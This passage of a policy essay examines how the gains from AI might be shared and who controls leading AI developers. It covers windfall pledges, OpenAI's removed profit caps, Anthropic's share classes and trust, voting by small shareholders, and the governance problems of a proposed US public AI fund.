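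A company that had signed could also try to avoid the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues have decent answers to the simplest tricks. The contract could count subsidiaries' profits, and a company that paid out its profits as dividends before meeting a binding debt would break the law. If a company that had signed sold its AI to one that hadn't, the sale price would count as profit.

A company that reports less profit is harder to deal with. Yelizarova points out in *The Missing Institution* that companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits, and considers the original clause "likely insufficient". The essay was written for the Windfall Trust, which promotes ways to share the gains from AI. AI developers already spend immense sums on computing, so a low profit would not look suspicious. O'Keefe and colleagues mention tying the donation to the company's market value instead. That is harder to push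 down without angering shareholders, but the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. The company could also promise new shares instead of cash, which would dilute existing shareholders' stakes.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), an earlier and shorter version of the proposal, accepts that taxing the profits might be better overall. It prefers to start with pledges because they need the consent of individual companies rather than a political majority, and because the money can cross borders. But it also lists protection against heavier taxes as one of the benefits to companies. If a company can escape its pledge, and the pledge helps persuade a legislature not to tax it, the public would have been better off without the pledge.

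### How OpenAI's profit caps ended

No leading developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's cap on investors' returns. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit's control to raise money. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose purpose was to benefit humanity. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the investor would have received $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received $2 billion.

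OpenAI abolished the caps in its recapitalisation of October 2025. The investors, the employees and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged their old claims for ordinary shares with no ceiling on their value. According to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), Microsoft holds 27 percent and the foundation 26 percent, but only the foundation appoints the board. The foundation can also receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values its holding at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, which makes the foundation the largest charity in the United States.

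Whether this was a good exchange depends on how well OpenAI does. If it does moderately well, the foundation probably gains, because it owns a quarter of the company from the start and needn't wait for investors to reach their caps. If OpenAI becomes one of the most profitable companies in history, the foundation loses, because investors and employees keep most of the money that would have exceeded the caps. But OpenAI had designed the caps for that situation, in which people who had lost their jobs to AI would most need the money.

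The change also shows why it matters who can amend a promise. The nonprofit benefited from the caps but also controlled the company that wanted to remove them, so the same directors had to look after both. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, had made part of a $40 billion funding round conditional on a new structure, while the public had no vote. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can go to court to protect charitable assets, negotiated conditions and then let the recapitalisation proceed. They got something for the public, because the foundation kept control and a very large stake, but they did not save the caps, which had lasted six years.

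The same two officials are the most likely to sue if the foundation misused its shares. A citizen could not sue for a payment, because the foundation owes nobody in particular a grant. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 0.02 percent of its year-end holdings. The comparison is slightly unfair because the foundation had only just received its shares and can't easily sell them. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the foundation has approved another $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. A payout of 5 percent a year, the rate that Sanders's office assumes for a public fund, would be more than $8 billion.

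### What Anthropic and its founders have promised

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. At the price in the November share offering, those shares would be worth $112 billion (ABC News, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). However, the company's offering document describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, with the timing and recipients undecided (Sataua, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, 2026). Nobody could therefore sue a founder who kept the shares, and investors could hardly claim that Anthropic had misled them, since the document discloses these terms.

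The founders could keep every promise and still give up very little power. Together they hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share. A founder can help decide how to cast those votes while keeping as little as 2 percent of the ordinary shares he or she held at the offering. Recipients of the other 98 percent would get the financial returns on those shares, but the founders would keep most of the control.

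Anthropic itself made a separate commitment in October 2026, when it announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5 percent of its shares. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, puts the stake at 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, or $9 for each person on Earth. The fund could donate to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2 percent of the company for every 50 percent that its value rises above a set baseline. The rate a company pays under the Windfall Clause would also rise with its success, but that increase would be mandatory, whereas Anthropic's board can decide to add nothing.

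The fund is a firmer commitment than the founders' pledge because Anthropic has already set the shares aside, but its legal form is weaker than that of OpenAI's foundation. Anthropic set it up as a wholly owned limited liability company so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. A charity has to use its assets for charitable purposes, and an attorney general can sue if it doesn't. No official enforces an ordinary company's purpose in this way, and its sole owner can usually rewrite its rules. Anthropic rules out spending the fund's shares on lobbying or political donations, but the public has no obvious way to enforce that restriction.

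Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that in American corporate law only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Delaware lets investors with at least $2 million of stock in a listed company of this type sue if the directors neglect that duty. But those investors have little reason to insist that the company give away the fund's shares, because doing so would dilute their own. The intended recipients have a reason to sue but no right to, and most don't yet know they are recipients.

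Voluntary promises still have some value. Google announced before its 2004 share offering that it would put about 1 percent of its equity and profits into philanthropy, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year. Anthropic's employees can already donate shares to charity, and the company matches these with shares of its own, although many employees can't give away the bulk of theirs until spring 2027. They can't take back shares they have donated. A developer that wanted people to trust its pledge could do the same on a larger scale by transferring shares now to an independent body whose rules it could not change.

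Large fortunes have a less encouraging record. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by ABC News, finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Even when a donor is generous, recipients without a vote depend on other people's politics. The mining company Union Minière made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb. O'Keefe and colleagues recount that in 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The Congolese had no say in the governor's decision to turn it down, which he made because he did not want to draw attention to the company's profits.

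### People in countries without an AI industry

An American fund, whether it came from the Sanders bill or from OpenAI's offer of 5 percent, would pay Americans. A call-centre worker in Manila who lost a job to an American AI system would get nothing from the fund. Yelizarova worries that companies that moved work to poor countries for the low wages could bring it home once machines became cheaper than the workers there. Those countries' governments would then have more people to support and less tax revenue to do it with. Yelizarova cites a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, of which only $1.7 trillion would reach developing countries outside China.

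Yelizarova proposes a global dividend, a regular payment to individuals from something like a sovereign wealth fund for the whole world. It would start with the poorest communities and expand as money came in. Yelizarova argues that everyone has a claim on the results of AI because companies built their systems from public data and centuries of accumulated human knowledge. Yelizarova wants to make that claim a legal right, but admits that lawyers would have to invent a way to attach such a right to every person. Neither the right nor the fund exists yet, so nobody could currently sue for payment.

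The money could come from several places. The fund might own shares in AI developers, chipmakers and cloud companies, which would give it a legal claim harder to evade than a promise to share profits. But it would have to get the shares early and guess correctly which companies will make money. AI developers might also make paying into the fund a condition of use for large customers that replace their workers. That would work only while every developer cooperated, since customers could otherwise switch to a cheaper one. Or governments might tax AI profits and give some of the revenue to the fund, which would require voters in rich countries to support a large new transfer abroad.

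Countries that import AI could try to tax it themselves. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like Britain that automates with AI owned abroad. Robots earn an ordinary return inside the country, where the government can tax it. The AI also earns a licence fee, set at about an eighth of national output, which goes to its foreign owner. Foreigners spend part of this money on shares in the country's businesses, and households that run short of cash sell some of theirs. Over time in the model, foreigners come to own about 70 percent of the country's capital, or nearly all of it if the fee rises as AI does more of the work.

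This result weakens the case for protecting people by giving them capital once. Citizens could start with a fair share of the national wealth and still lose most of it, even if no government seized anything. In Wossnig's model, most of the obvious taxes fail to prevent this. Taxes on corporate profits, robots or computing largely miss the licence fee, and a wealth tax on residents can't reach owners who live elsewhere. A tax at source works, either on the AI company's sales in the country or on the fee as it crosses the border.

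The 70 percent figure assumes that foreign AI owners can go on charging a fee equal to an eighth of everything the country produces, so it is not a forecast. If AI software's share of income shrinks in the long run, as Growiec and colleagues expect, the drift would be slower. The finding about which taxes reach the money is more useful because it holds whether the fee is large or small.

But a tax at source also requires leverage. A country can demand payment if AI companies want access to its customers and their home government does not retaliate. Canada, a rich country with 40 million people, dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Smaller and poorer countries would find it harder to hold out. For their citizens, a voluntary pledge has one advantage over any tax or national fund, since a developer can decide to include them, but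 they would have no vote on that decision at the company or in the country that regulates it.

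## Can millions of small shareholders steer an AI company?

Unlike a person waiting on a pledge, a shareholder has a vote in the company. Supporters of universal basic capital hope that citizens would use it. But few small shareholders vote, and the founders of the leading AI developers have mostly structured their companies so that outsiders' votes hardly count.

### What a share lets its owner do

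The cash-flow right in an ordinary share doesn't let its owner demand a dividend. The directors decide whether to pay one, and a growing company may pay nothing for years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document behind Anthropic's share offering, has a section titled "There Will Be No Dividends". Shareholders who need cash from a company that pays no dividends have to sell shares.

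An ordinary share in an American company usually also carries these control rights:

- Voting for directors, typically once a year. The directors hire and dismiss the chief executive.
- Approving or rejecting a merger, or a change to the charter, which is the company's founding document. Shareholders can normally only accept or refuse what the board puts to them.
- Proposing resolutions. Under thresholds that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, set in 2020, the proposer must have held at least $2,000 of stock for three years, or more stock for less time. Most of these resolutions only advise the board.
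- Suing directors who breach their duties. Any damages usually go to the company, so the shareholder who sues gains little.
- Selling. If many owners sell, the price falls and the company finds it harder to raise money.

Under Delaware law, the board and the managers it appoints, rather than shareholders, still decide what an AI company builds, which customers it serves and when it switches a system off. And if citizens could not sell their shares, as Growiec and colleagues recommend for basic capital, they would lose the one right a small shareholder can use alone.

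### Why small shareholders rarely vote

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described how ownership of large companies had separated from control of them. Among the 200 largest American companies outside finance, they found that managers controlled 44 percent by number and 58 percent by wealth, because no shareholder owned enough to challenge them. At the Pennsylvania Railroad, the largest holder had less than 1 percent of the stock. Managers picked the candidates for the board and collected the shareholders' voting forms, so in practice they chose the board members who supervised them.

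Universal ownership would take this much further. If about 340 million people equally held half of a company's votes, each would have about one 680-millionth of the total. Suppose the company was worth $1 trillion and every share carried one vote. Each person's stake would be worth about $1,470, and a better board that raised the company's value by 1 percent would make each of them about $15 richer. That is little reward for an evening spent reading about the candidates, even for someone whose vote was certain to decide the election. No citizen would have that certainty, so it makes sense for each to leave the work to the others.

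Some people vote anyway. *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (2022), by Alon Brav, Matthew Cain and Jonathon Zytnick, uses nearly complete American voting records to show that individuals vote about a third of the shares they own, compared with about 80 percent for shareholders as a whole. It also finds that individuals who vote tend to punish the managers of companies that perform badly.

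A turnout of one third would waste most of the citizens' voting power. If citizens held half the votes, they would cast only about a sixth of the company's total. If they then split 60 to 40, the majority's margin would be about 3 percent of the total, which a single investment fund with 4 percent could overturn. If one owner held the other half, that owner would win every contest in which even one citizen did not vote.

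The cinema chain AMC is probably the best recent test of what small shareholders can do when they care. In 2021 about four million individuals, many of them connected through internet forums, owned more than 80 percent of its stock. The board wanted permission to issue new shares, which would have diluted their holdings, and twice withdrew the request when they objected. In 2022 it used an existing power to issue a different security with the same voting weight. It arranged for an agent to vote on behalf of holders of the new security who didn't vote, in the same proportions as those who did, and sold a large block to a hedge fund that had agreed to support the board. The proposal to allow new shares passed in March 2023. The original shareholders sued and got some extra stock in a settlement, but the dilution went ahead.

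AMC's shareholders were unusually enthusiastic and faced no founder with extra votes, but they only delayed a determined board.

### Who votes in their place

Most small investors own shares through funds, and the fund's manager votes for them. The three largest managers of index funds, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies, according to a 2019 estimate by the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst. Pooled this way, small savings can influence a company. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm that owned about 0.02 percent of Exxon, won three seats on the oil company's board because large fund managers backed its candidates. But the managers chose how to vote, and most of the savers in their funds probably never heard about it.

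Since 2022 some fund managers have let investors choose a voting policy. An investor might pick a policy that follows the board's recommendations, or one that favours environmental and social resolutions, and the manager votes that investor's portion of the fund accordingly. At BlackRock, clients with nearly a quarter of the eligible money had joined by about the start of 2025, but these were mainly pension funds and other institutions. Vanguard offered the choice to roughly four million individual investors for the 2025 season of company meetings, and about 82,000 of them, or 2 percent, took it up.

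That was about twice as many people as the year before, so participation may keep growing. But the menus are very general, and an investor who wanted AI developers to release new models more slowly would find no policy for that. If holders of Trump Accounts had the same choice and used it at the same rate, the fund managers would still decide how to cast 98 percent of the votes.

### Who controls the leading AI developers

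A fund manager can vote only the shares it has, and technology founders often keep shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg has Meta shares that carry ten votes each, which gives him about 61 percent of the votes with about 13 percent of the stock. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, which also sells a class of share with no vote. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which took over the AI developer xAI in February 2026. Before that merger, he had roughly 42 percent of SpaceX's stock and 79 percent of its votes.

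Investors in Meta have proposed one vote per share year after year. The proposals have failed every time, even though they usually win about a quarter of all votes, which is well over half of the votes Zuckerberg doesn't control.

Founder control is also becoming more common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. About 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control helps, because founders who can demand extra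 votes may run more promising companies. But a citizen who only wanted income would have little reason to insist on a vote.

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each. A single Class F share, held by the founders' joint company, carries 50.1 percent of the general vote but has no claim on profits. Class A shares together have only the rest, however many Anthropic sells. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four through its own special share. So an investor who bought every Class A share on the market still couldn't elect any director against the founders' wishes. In a passage that Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic warned buyers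 that they generally could not change the result of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

The trust is meant to represent the public. When Anthropic created it in 2023, it could elect one of five directors, with the number due to rise in stages to a majority (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic intends the trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, to have no financial interest in the company, so that they can balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. But the existing trustees, not the public, appoint new ones, and trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

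Public shareholders would gain some influence if the founders disagreed or left. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share also disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company for a period of 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three directors, but the trust would still elect four, and its power does not expire.

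At OpenAI, outside shareholders have even less say over the board, and most people can't become shareholders at all. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview reported by Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation keeps its sole power to appoint directors for as long as it holds its special Class N stock, under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025). (Anthropic also has a Class N, but those shares generally carry no vote.)

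Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes further conditions that Delaware's attorney general obtained. On safety and security, the directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests, and a committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. Citizens with OpenAI shares therefore couldn't push the company to take risks for a bigger payout, nor could they make it more cautious.

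### What a stake of 5, 25 or 50 percent could do

The table compares what an investor could do with different amounts of stock. It assumes the investor bought existing voting shares of the kind open to outsiders. The percentages for Meta and Anthropic are rough estimates of the investor's share of the general vote.

| Stake | Company with one vote per share | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
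| 5% | Can tip a close vote, but needs allies to elect a director | 2% of votes | 4% of votes | Appoints no directors |
| 25% | Often the largest holder, and can win seats or stop a merger with a few allies | 11% of votes | 20% of votes | Appoints no directors |
| 50% | Can block anything that needs a majority, and with one more vote can elect the board | 22% of votes, so Zuckerberg still wins | 40% of votes, so the founders still win | Appoints no directors |

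OpenAI's reported offer of 5 percent would bring almost no control unless the deal added special rights. The Sanders bill would bring much more because it covers every class of stock. Half of the ordinary shares alone would leave the present controllers in charge. Under the bill, the Treasury would presumably also receive a second founders' share and a second trust share at Anthropic, and as many special shares as the foundation has at OpenAI.

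Amazon and Google already own large non-voting stakes in Anthropic, which Zinner puts at 14.6 percent and 13.4 percent, all in Class N. Anthropic also depends on its suppliers. It has about $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses rent payments. Zinner cautions that these rights don't prove any supplier has put pressure on the company. Still, a supplier could do so by withholding chips or money, while citizens given shares would have nothing similar to withhold.

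Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. So if Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund gave its 5 percent of the company to ordinary people, the recipients would probably gain votes the fund lacks, but together they would have only about 4 percent of the general vote.

### Bostrom's case for wide shareholding

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes wide shareholding as part of a system for governing the most advanced AI. One or more companies with shareholders from all over the world would develop AGI under a government's rules for responsible development. The companies would have stronger corporate governance and some protection against seizure of the owners' property. Countries could add international agreements where these were useful and feasible.

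Other writers have called for a state project like the one that built the atomic bomb, or for a new international organisation. Bostrom describes the open-investment model as "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo partly resembles. He offers it for comparison with the alternatives, without claiming great confidence in it. Its main attraction is that it relies on tested rules of property and company law, whereas nobody knows how a new institution would behave under pressure. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* makes this argument and explains that both individuals and foreign governments could invest. Foreigners who owned part of an American developer would share in its success and might feel less need to race against it.

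Critics object that a company run for its shareholders is a poor place to make decisions that everyone's survival may depend on. Owners who want a return may favour speed, and the people who bear the danger include billions who own no shares. Stronger corporate governance and government rules are supposed to deal with this, but then the board and the government restrain the company, rather than the small shareholders.

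Permission to buy shares also does little for people without savings. Someone would have to give them the shares, as the basic capital schemes propose. Even then, Bostrom's model could spread income and goodwill quite widely while leaving control with those who have it now. The model works about as well if small shareholders never vote, so it is weak support for the idea that they could steer an AI company.

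### Ways to pool small votes

Small shareholders in several European countries have formed associations that collect members' votes, question directors at annual meetings and go to court. The Dutch association VEB was one of the groups behind a €1.3 billion settlement for investors in Fortis, a bank that collapsed in 2008. These associations are good at recovering money after a disaster but find it harder to gather a majority beforehand, because shareholders benefit from their work whether or not they join.

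Managers can pool votes too. In September 2025, SEC staff allowed Exxon to offer its individual shareholders a standing instruction to vote with the board, so they don't have to review each proposal. This is a convenient way to raise turnout, but it strengthens the people whom shareholders are supposed to supervise.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that writers, researchers and other producers of information bargain with AI companies through trusted organisations. Such an organisation could refuse to license its members' future work. A pool of citizen shareholders could organise in the same way but would have only its votes to bargain with, because the company would already have its capital and could carry on without the shareholders' cooperation.

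A citizens' assembly would make better use of small shareholders' votes. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales and the political theorist Hélène Landemore have argued for assemblies of investors in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*. A universal scheme could choose 500 owners by lot, pay them for their time and let them hear from the company and its critics. With one vote in 500, each member would have reason to study the issues. The assembly would then instruct a trustee to vote everyone's shares, instead of only the third that might otherwise be voted. The assembly would depend on whoever paid for it and chose its experts, and the owners would need a way to sue or replace a trustee who ignored it. The problem is similar when a state appoints the trustees.

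An assembly still couldn't outvote a founder with most of the votes, but a class vote might let small shareholders block some decisions. Under Delaware law, the holders of a class of stock vote separately on a charter change that would harm that class's particular rights. A charter could also require the consent of a special citizens' class before the company diluted that class, moved abroad or sold its main AI business. Trammell and Ho mention vetoes for minority shareholders as one of many possible designs. Anthropic already has a similar arrangement for its staff, whose Class E shares carry no claim on profits and vote only on certain matters.

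How the majority is counted would matter a great deal. If the company needed consent from most of the class, and only a third of citizens voted, it could not make even harmless changes, and its managers would soon press for a lower threshold. If it needed only a majority of the votes cast, a small organised group could decide for everyone. An assembly that cast the votes of the whole class would avoid both problems.

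A veto of this kind would give citizens some leverage, because the company would need their consent. They could block a harmful decision, but they couldn't force the board to pay a dividend or switch off a dangerous system. At Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and Anthropic, the founders have enough votes to defeat a charter change they dislike, so citizens would get the veto only if the founders agreed to it or a law required it.

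## If the state votes the shares, do citizens control them?

A public fund avoids the low turnout that weakens small shareholders, because one body votes all the shares. That body can attend every meeting and casts all its votes the same way. But citizens then depend on the fund's managers, whom they did not choose and mostly could not name.

### From the voter to the boardroom

If the Sanders bill were law and most Americans wanted AI developers to test new models for longer before releasing them, they would have to elect politicians who agreed. Those politicians would have to pick commissioners who agreed, and the commissioners would have to find directors willing to argue for longer testing on each company's board. Those directors would then have to win the board's vote.

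Elections give citizens only weak influence over how the state votes the shares. Americans choose a president based on the economy, immigration and many other issues, and the candidate with the best views on AI companies may be wrong about everything else. The commissioners are not elected, and the bill gives citizens no way to nominate, instruct or remove them.

Congressional leaders would have much more say. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the Senate majority leader draws up the lists of candidates for four seats, including the chair, and the Speaker of the House draws up the lists for the other three. Senator Bernie Sanders's office describes the names as bipartisan, but the minority party's leaders draw up no lists. A senior member of that party has only a right to be consulted, and only for five seats. If one party ran both chambers, its leaders would write all seven lists. The bill caps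 commissioners from one party at four, but those leaders could still fill the remaining seats with friendly independents.

The commissioners would vote half the stock of every large AI developer, data-centre operator and maker of AI chips, but the bill pays them by the day and caps their executive director's salary below $200,000. They would know much less about each company than its managers do, and would depend on those managers for most of their information.

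They would also have a lot of discretion. The bill requires them to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, without ranking these goals. A commission that wanted longer testing could appeal to public safety, and one that wanted cheap models released quickly could appeal to competition. Nobody could sue a fund-appointed director for advancing any of the five. That protects the director from investors who want more profit, but a citizen who thought the director had chosen the wrong goal couldn't sue either.

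Another rule might stop the commission from using its votes to get longer testing. The commission may not vote its shares in competing companies in a way that has the effect of coordinating how they compete. There is good reason for this rule, since a single owner of half of every AI company could otherwise run them as a cartel. But a developer that tests for longer than its rivals will lose customers to them, so the obvious way to get longer tests is to require them at every company at once. An ordinary safety law could do that, but the commission might not be allowed to, even with half the votes at every company.

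Citizens could at least see how the commission voted, because it would have to publish its votes every quarter. But much of what matters happens in board meetings. The bill requires an annual report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, yet it also forbids commissioners to serve on those boards. Read literally, the requirement covers nobody, and the representatives who do sit on the boards need not report, though a one-line amendment could fix this.

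Even loyal directors might not have enough votes to act. Half the stock would usually give the state about half the board seats, which is enough to stop a merger but not to order longer testing unless another director agrees. If managers can release a model without asking the board, an evenly split board can't stop them either.

### Commissioners whom a president could fire

The commissioners' main protection was the bill's limit on the president's power to fire them. That protection ended eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, when the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a clause with the same wording in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. The clause had protected members of the Federal Trade Commission since 1914. President Trump had fired two of them because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The court held, by six votes to three, that officials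 who wield executive power must answer to the president, and it overruled a precedent from 1935.

Law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who had proposed the tax that Sanders's bill puts into practice, describe the AI commission in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* as modelled on the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, whose independence is supposed to shield it from political pressure. On the same day, the court let the bank's governors keep their protection from removal, but it relied on the bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new commission inside the Treasury would have no such history.

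It is safer to assume that a president could fire all seven commissioners, though the bill's defenders still have one decent argument. The court declined to define the limits of executive power, so they could argue that voting shares falls outside it. Any investor can vote shares, whereas the Federal Trade Commission writes binding rules and takes companies to court. But the justices described executive power as carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties, and a commission that used its votes to make private companies serve five goals set by Congress would come close to doing that.

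There would then be fewer steps between citizens and the companies, which some people would consider an improvement. The court's majority argued that officials who answer only to themselves aren't accountable to the public, whereas voters know whom to blame for what a president does. But the president would also gain half the votes at every leading AI developer, and so some influence over what the most widely used chatbots tell people before an election. Voters could judge how the president used that power only once every four years, in the same vote that covers every other issue.

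Congress could make a takeover harder. The Congressional Research Service suggests two rules that the court has not questioned: a quorum, which is a minimum number of members who must be present before an agency acts, and a requirement that decisions have more than a bare majority. The bill contains neither. If the commission needed five votes out of seven, members of one party could not act alone, and a president who fired three opponents would leave it unable to act instead of gaining control of it. But while nobody voted the public's half of the shares, the founders would win every vote with the other half.

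### What Washington's existing shares can do

By December 2026, the American government had acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and Trump had reportedly suggested investing in the chipmaker Nvidia too. Such totals depend on what one counts. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard*, for example, includes pending deals and unused options to buy shares. *When Washington Takes a Stake*, a note from the investment bank Jefferies, describes nearly all of the government's holdings as deliberately passive minority stakes.

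The largest stake is in Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, paying with $8.9 billion Intel was already due to receive under two federal programmes. Intel announced that the government would get no board seat or right to inside information. Intel (2025) added in a securities filing that the Commerce Department must, with some exceptions, vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against anyone else's. The deal also cancelled Intel's obligation to share profits or return money under an earlier $2.2 billion grant.

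The public's votes strengthen Intel's managers. If the government votes its full 9.9 percent with the board and other shareholders vote 80 percent of their stock, investors who want to defeat the board must win about 57 percent of the other shareholders' votes instead of a bare majority. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said that the government would hold non-voting shares and so could not meddle, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). Non-voting shares would have been better for the public.

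Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect a negotiated stake in AI companies to turn out much the same. Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman have favoured a voluntary arrangement, and the two professors predict that the parties would bargain in private and settle on non-voting shares or a cut of revenue. They suspect the companies would get lighter regulation in return. They also warn that this administration or the next could undo such a contract without asking the public. Intel's terms support them on both counts. The department may sell its available shares after a year if it sells to a broad group of investors, and Intel warned its shareholders that a court or Congress might find the transaction unauthorised.

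Still, a negotiated deal can include control if the government asks for it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the U.S. government demanded a "golden share", which carries vetoes over certain decisions but no ordinary claim on profits. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It reversed the decision after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick objected and the administration made clear it could use its veto. A share that gave the government control but no income thus did more for the plant's workers than a shareholder vote with the government's $8.9 billion of Intel stock could have done. But the company's charter gives the vetoes to Trump or his nominee while he is president, so the workers' success depended on the president wanting the same outcome.

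Presidents can also pressure companies without owning any shares. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, the same month Intel agreed to the deal. Tan kept his job after a meeting at the White House, and the government got its stake. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention that federal directives made Anthropic abruptly take its Fable model offline. They present this as a warning to companies that rely on informal dealings with the government, and argue that a statute would be more predictable. The episode also shows that the state had more power over Anthropic as a regulator than a 5 percent shareholder would have had.

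In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public ownership but object to how Trump has pursued it. They want ownership to give people a say in how a few companies remake work and public debate, and they complain that the administration began buying shares with almost no public debate. Citizens can hardly tell the government how to vote its shares if they can't find out what it owns. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* that the government keeps no single list of its holdings, which at least four agencies manage. In July, the most complete public account came from a think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations. The Intel stake had grown to $42 billion by then, but no budget document showed the gain because federal rules treat share purchases as spending.

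Roytburg contrasts the government's current portfolio with the bank rescue of 2008, when it also bought large amounts of stock. Congress gave the 2008 programme its own inspector general, an oversight panel and regular audits, but today's portfolio has none of these. Accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's stake had sent the price up. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says the president's children manage the assets. The Sanders bill would require its commissioners to sell their AI shares, but not the president who appoints them.

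### Would an owner still regulate?

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, his co-author on a book about AI and democracy, accept the senator's goals but expect public ownership to defeat them. If the public's wealth rises with the value of AI companies, they argue, the government has a reason to remove regulations, tolerate the exploitation of workers and suppress competition. A fund that held Nvidia shares would gain from higher chip sales just as a private investor would. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect government favours worth more than the stock they give up.

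They made this argument in early June, before Sanders published the bill, which addresses part of it. They compare the fund with public pension funds, whose managers have a legal duty to earn money for members and so rarely push companies to behave better. Under the bill, the commission would have no duty to maximise returns, so Bearer-Friend and Polcz can fairly reply that its directors could vote for a safety measure that cost the company money.

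But Congress, not the commission, would write the laws, and its members would have $350 billion a year to spend if the fund reached the size that Sanders expects. Suppose they considered a safety law that investors thought would permanently reduce AI companies' profits by 10 percent. The fund would lose roughly $700 billion in value, perhaps within a day, and the yearly payment would fall by $35 billion. Every voter who received a cheque would have a small reason to oppose the law, however good the commission's intentions were.

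Schneier and his co-author prefer taxation, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to tax the energy that data centres use. A tax creates the same conflict of interest to a lesser degree, since the Treasury would collect more as companies built more data centres. The government already takes 21 cents of each additional dollar of taxable corporate profit. If it also owned half of the company, its share of that dollar would rise to about 60 cents. A government that both taxes and regulates companies already has some conflict of interest, so the case against ownership is that it would nearly triple that conflict.

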